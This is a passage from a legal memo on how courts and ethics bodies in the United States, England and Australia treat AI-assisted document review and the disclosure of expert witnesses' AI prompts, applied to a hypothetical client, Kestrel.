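Two federal rulings from the fall of 2026 conflict on that duty. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, a pollution case in Connecticut, the plaintiff's expert had used GPT-4o to filter documents for her report. Twigger (2026), in *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*, reports that in November a district judge affirmed an order to disclose every prompt the expert or her team had used. He held that the prompts used to choose her documents were part of the basis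 for her opinions. The plaintiff had already told the other side that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, so it couldn't supply a complete record.

In September, a Nevada judge had protected another expert's prompts in *Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*. National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book* explains that the judge compared them to online research queries, which reveal what the expert considers important. The expert still had to disclose the AI's summaries of court decisions because he had consulted them in forming his opinions. Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026) notes that the summaries were also the only place to check for invented citations.

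These rulings are about witnesses, so they don't decide whether Kestrel's attorneys must disclose the prompts they use to find responsive documents. But if Kestrel hires an engineer to testify about the seal, the engineer should save every prompt from the first day, including failed attempts. Kestrel can argue later about which ones it has to disclose.

### Should the producing party have to show its results?

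The producing party can argue that it knows its own files best and is responsible for searching them, so the other side should have to show that something went wrong before asking how the search was done. Disputes about method cost money and rarely help decide the case. Holland & Knight (2026), a firm writing from the defense side, reports that prosecutors often demand details of TAR protocols and sometimes insist that companies apply generative AI before narrowing a collection with search terms. The firm responds that collecting and storing data is still expensive, and that companies reasonably use AI to reduce the cost of discovery, not to expand its scope. Metrics can also mislead. If Kestrel discloses an estimated recall of 82%, the city may treat the other 18% as hidden evidence, even if most of it is duplicates and marginal documents.

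The requesting party's best argument is that only the producing party can measure elusion, so under *Schulte* the city would need evidence of a gap before it could see the numbers most likely to reveal one. Cheaper review should also count when a court weighs burden, and ComplexDiscovery notes that *Schulte* doesn't rule this out. If software makes the final calls, no one has read most of the excluded documents, so testing them matters more. Early disclosure can also save money. Hixson pointed out that if the FTC's sample showed Uber had trained its software badly, he could order Uber to retrain it.

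The requesting party has the better argument on burden when it asks for a result the other side has already calculated, because sending one figure takes almost no effort. But the figure is of little use without the sampling method behind it, as with the Redgrave reviewers' 100%. The producing party has a stronger objection to demands for every prompt or for new tests. A reasonable agreement at the start of a case would cover the sampling design, the result, and any responsive documents in the sample that the review missed, but keep the attorneys' reasoning private.

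Without such an agreement, the requesting party has to look for gaps from outside. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources and looking for missing custodians and email threads. Suppose the city has 60 emails about leaking seals from Kestrel's 22 custodians, but only 42 appear in the production. This suggests recall of about 70% for that kind of email, give or take 12 percentage points. The estimate isn't reliable for internal memos, but the 18 missing emails are a specific deficiency that Kestrel would have to explain.

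### Professional guidance in the United States

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. Lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies for using AI and make sure the lawyers and staff they supervise are trained and follow the rules. A client must give informed consent before anyone enters the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

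How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The same reasoning supports sampling in document review, as long as the sample resembles the documents the team applies the result to. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules. In Opinion 705, from February 2025, the Texas ethics committee also tells lawyers to verify AI output but doesn't set out a procedure for document review.

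Model agreements give more detailed guidance. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) has separate validation and disclosure steps for the review and for documents that search terms excluded. Parties can adopt such terms but are not required to.

No US federal rule prescribes where in a document review an attorney must intervene, and neither does Formal Opinion 512. Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry, followed by a signature at the end. A court can be more specific. In the Broiler Chicken litigation, the order called for a subject-matter expert to code the validation sample. Otherwise, the legal team decides where attorneys step in and has to be able to defend those decisions.

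### England and Australia

Practice Direction 57AD, which governs disclosure in the Business and Property Courts of England and Wales, requires a party's lawyers to review any claim to privilege and satisfy themselves that it is properly made. It doesn't require a lawyer to read each document for relevance.

The Practice Direction also moves much of the argument about method to the start of the case. The parties' lawyers must cooperate on using technology, and the parties set out their proposed searches in a shared Disclosure Review Document. If they decide against TAR, they should explain why, particularly when the review covers more than 50,000 documents. Under this system, Kestrel might have to justify using people instead of software.

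English courts have said less so far about generative AI as the final decision-maker. Whittaker thinks the reasoning in *Schulte* may appeal to lawyers in England and Wales (*AI-Assisted Disclosure*). In *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal, which has its own procedural rules, declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery, which relies on a law firm's account, the tribunal considered the technology generally acceptable as a supplement to human review, with rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

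In Australia, the rules differ between courts. The Supreme Court of Victoria's practice note on technology in civil litigation treats TAR as ordinarily an acceptable way to conduct a reasonable search in larger cases. In New South Wales, a Supreme Court practice note that took effect in February 2025 restricts what lawyers may enter into generative AI. Before they upload documents that the other side had to disclose, the lawyer responsible must be satisfied that the material will stay in a controlled, confidential environment, won't be used outside the case, and won't train the model. The New South Wales note requires this judgment before upload, but Australian teams must still decide for themselves where attorneys should check the software's relevance calls.
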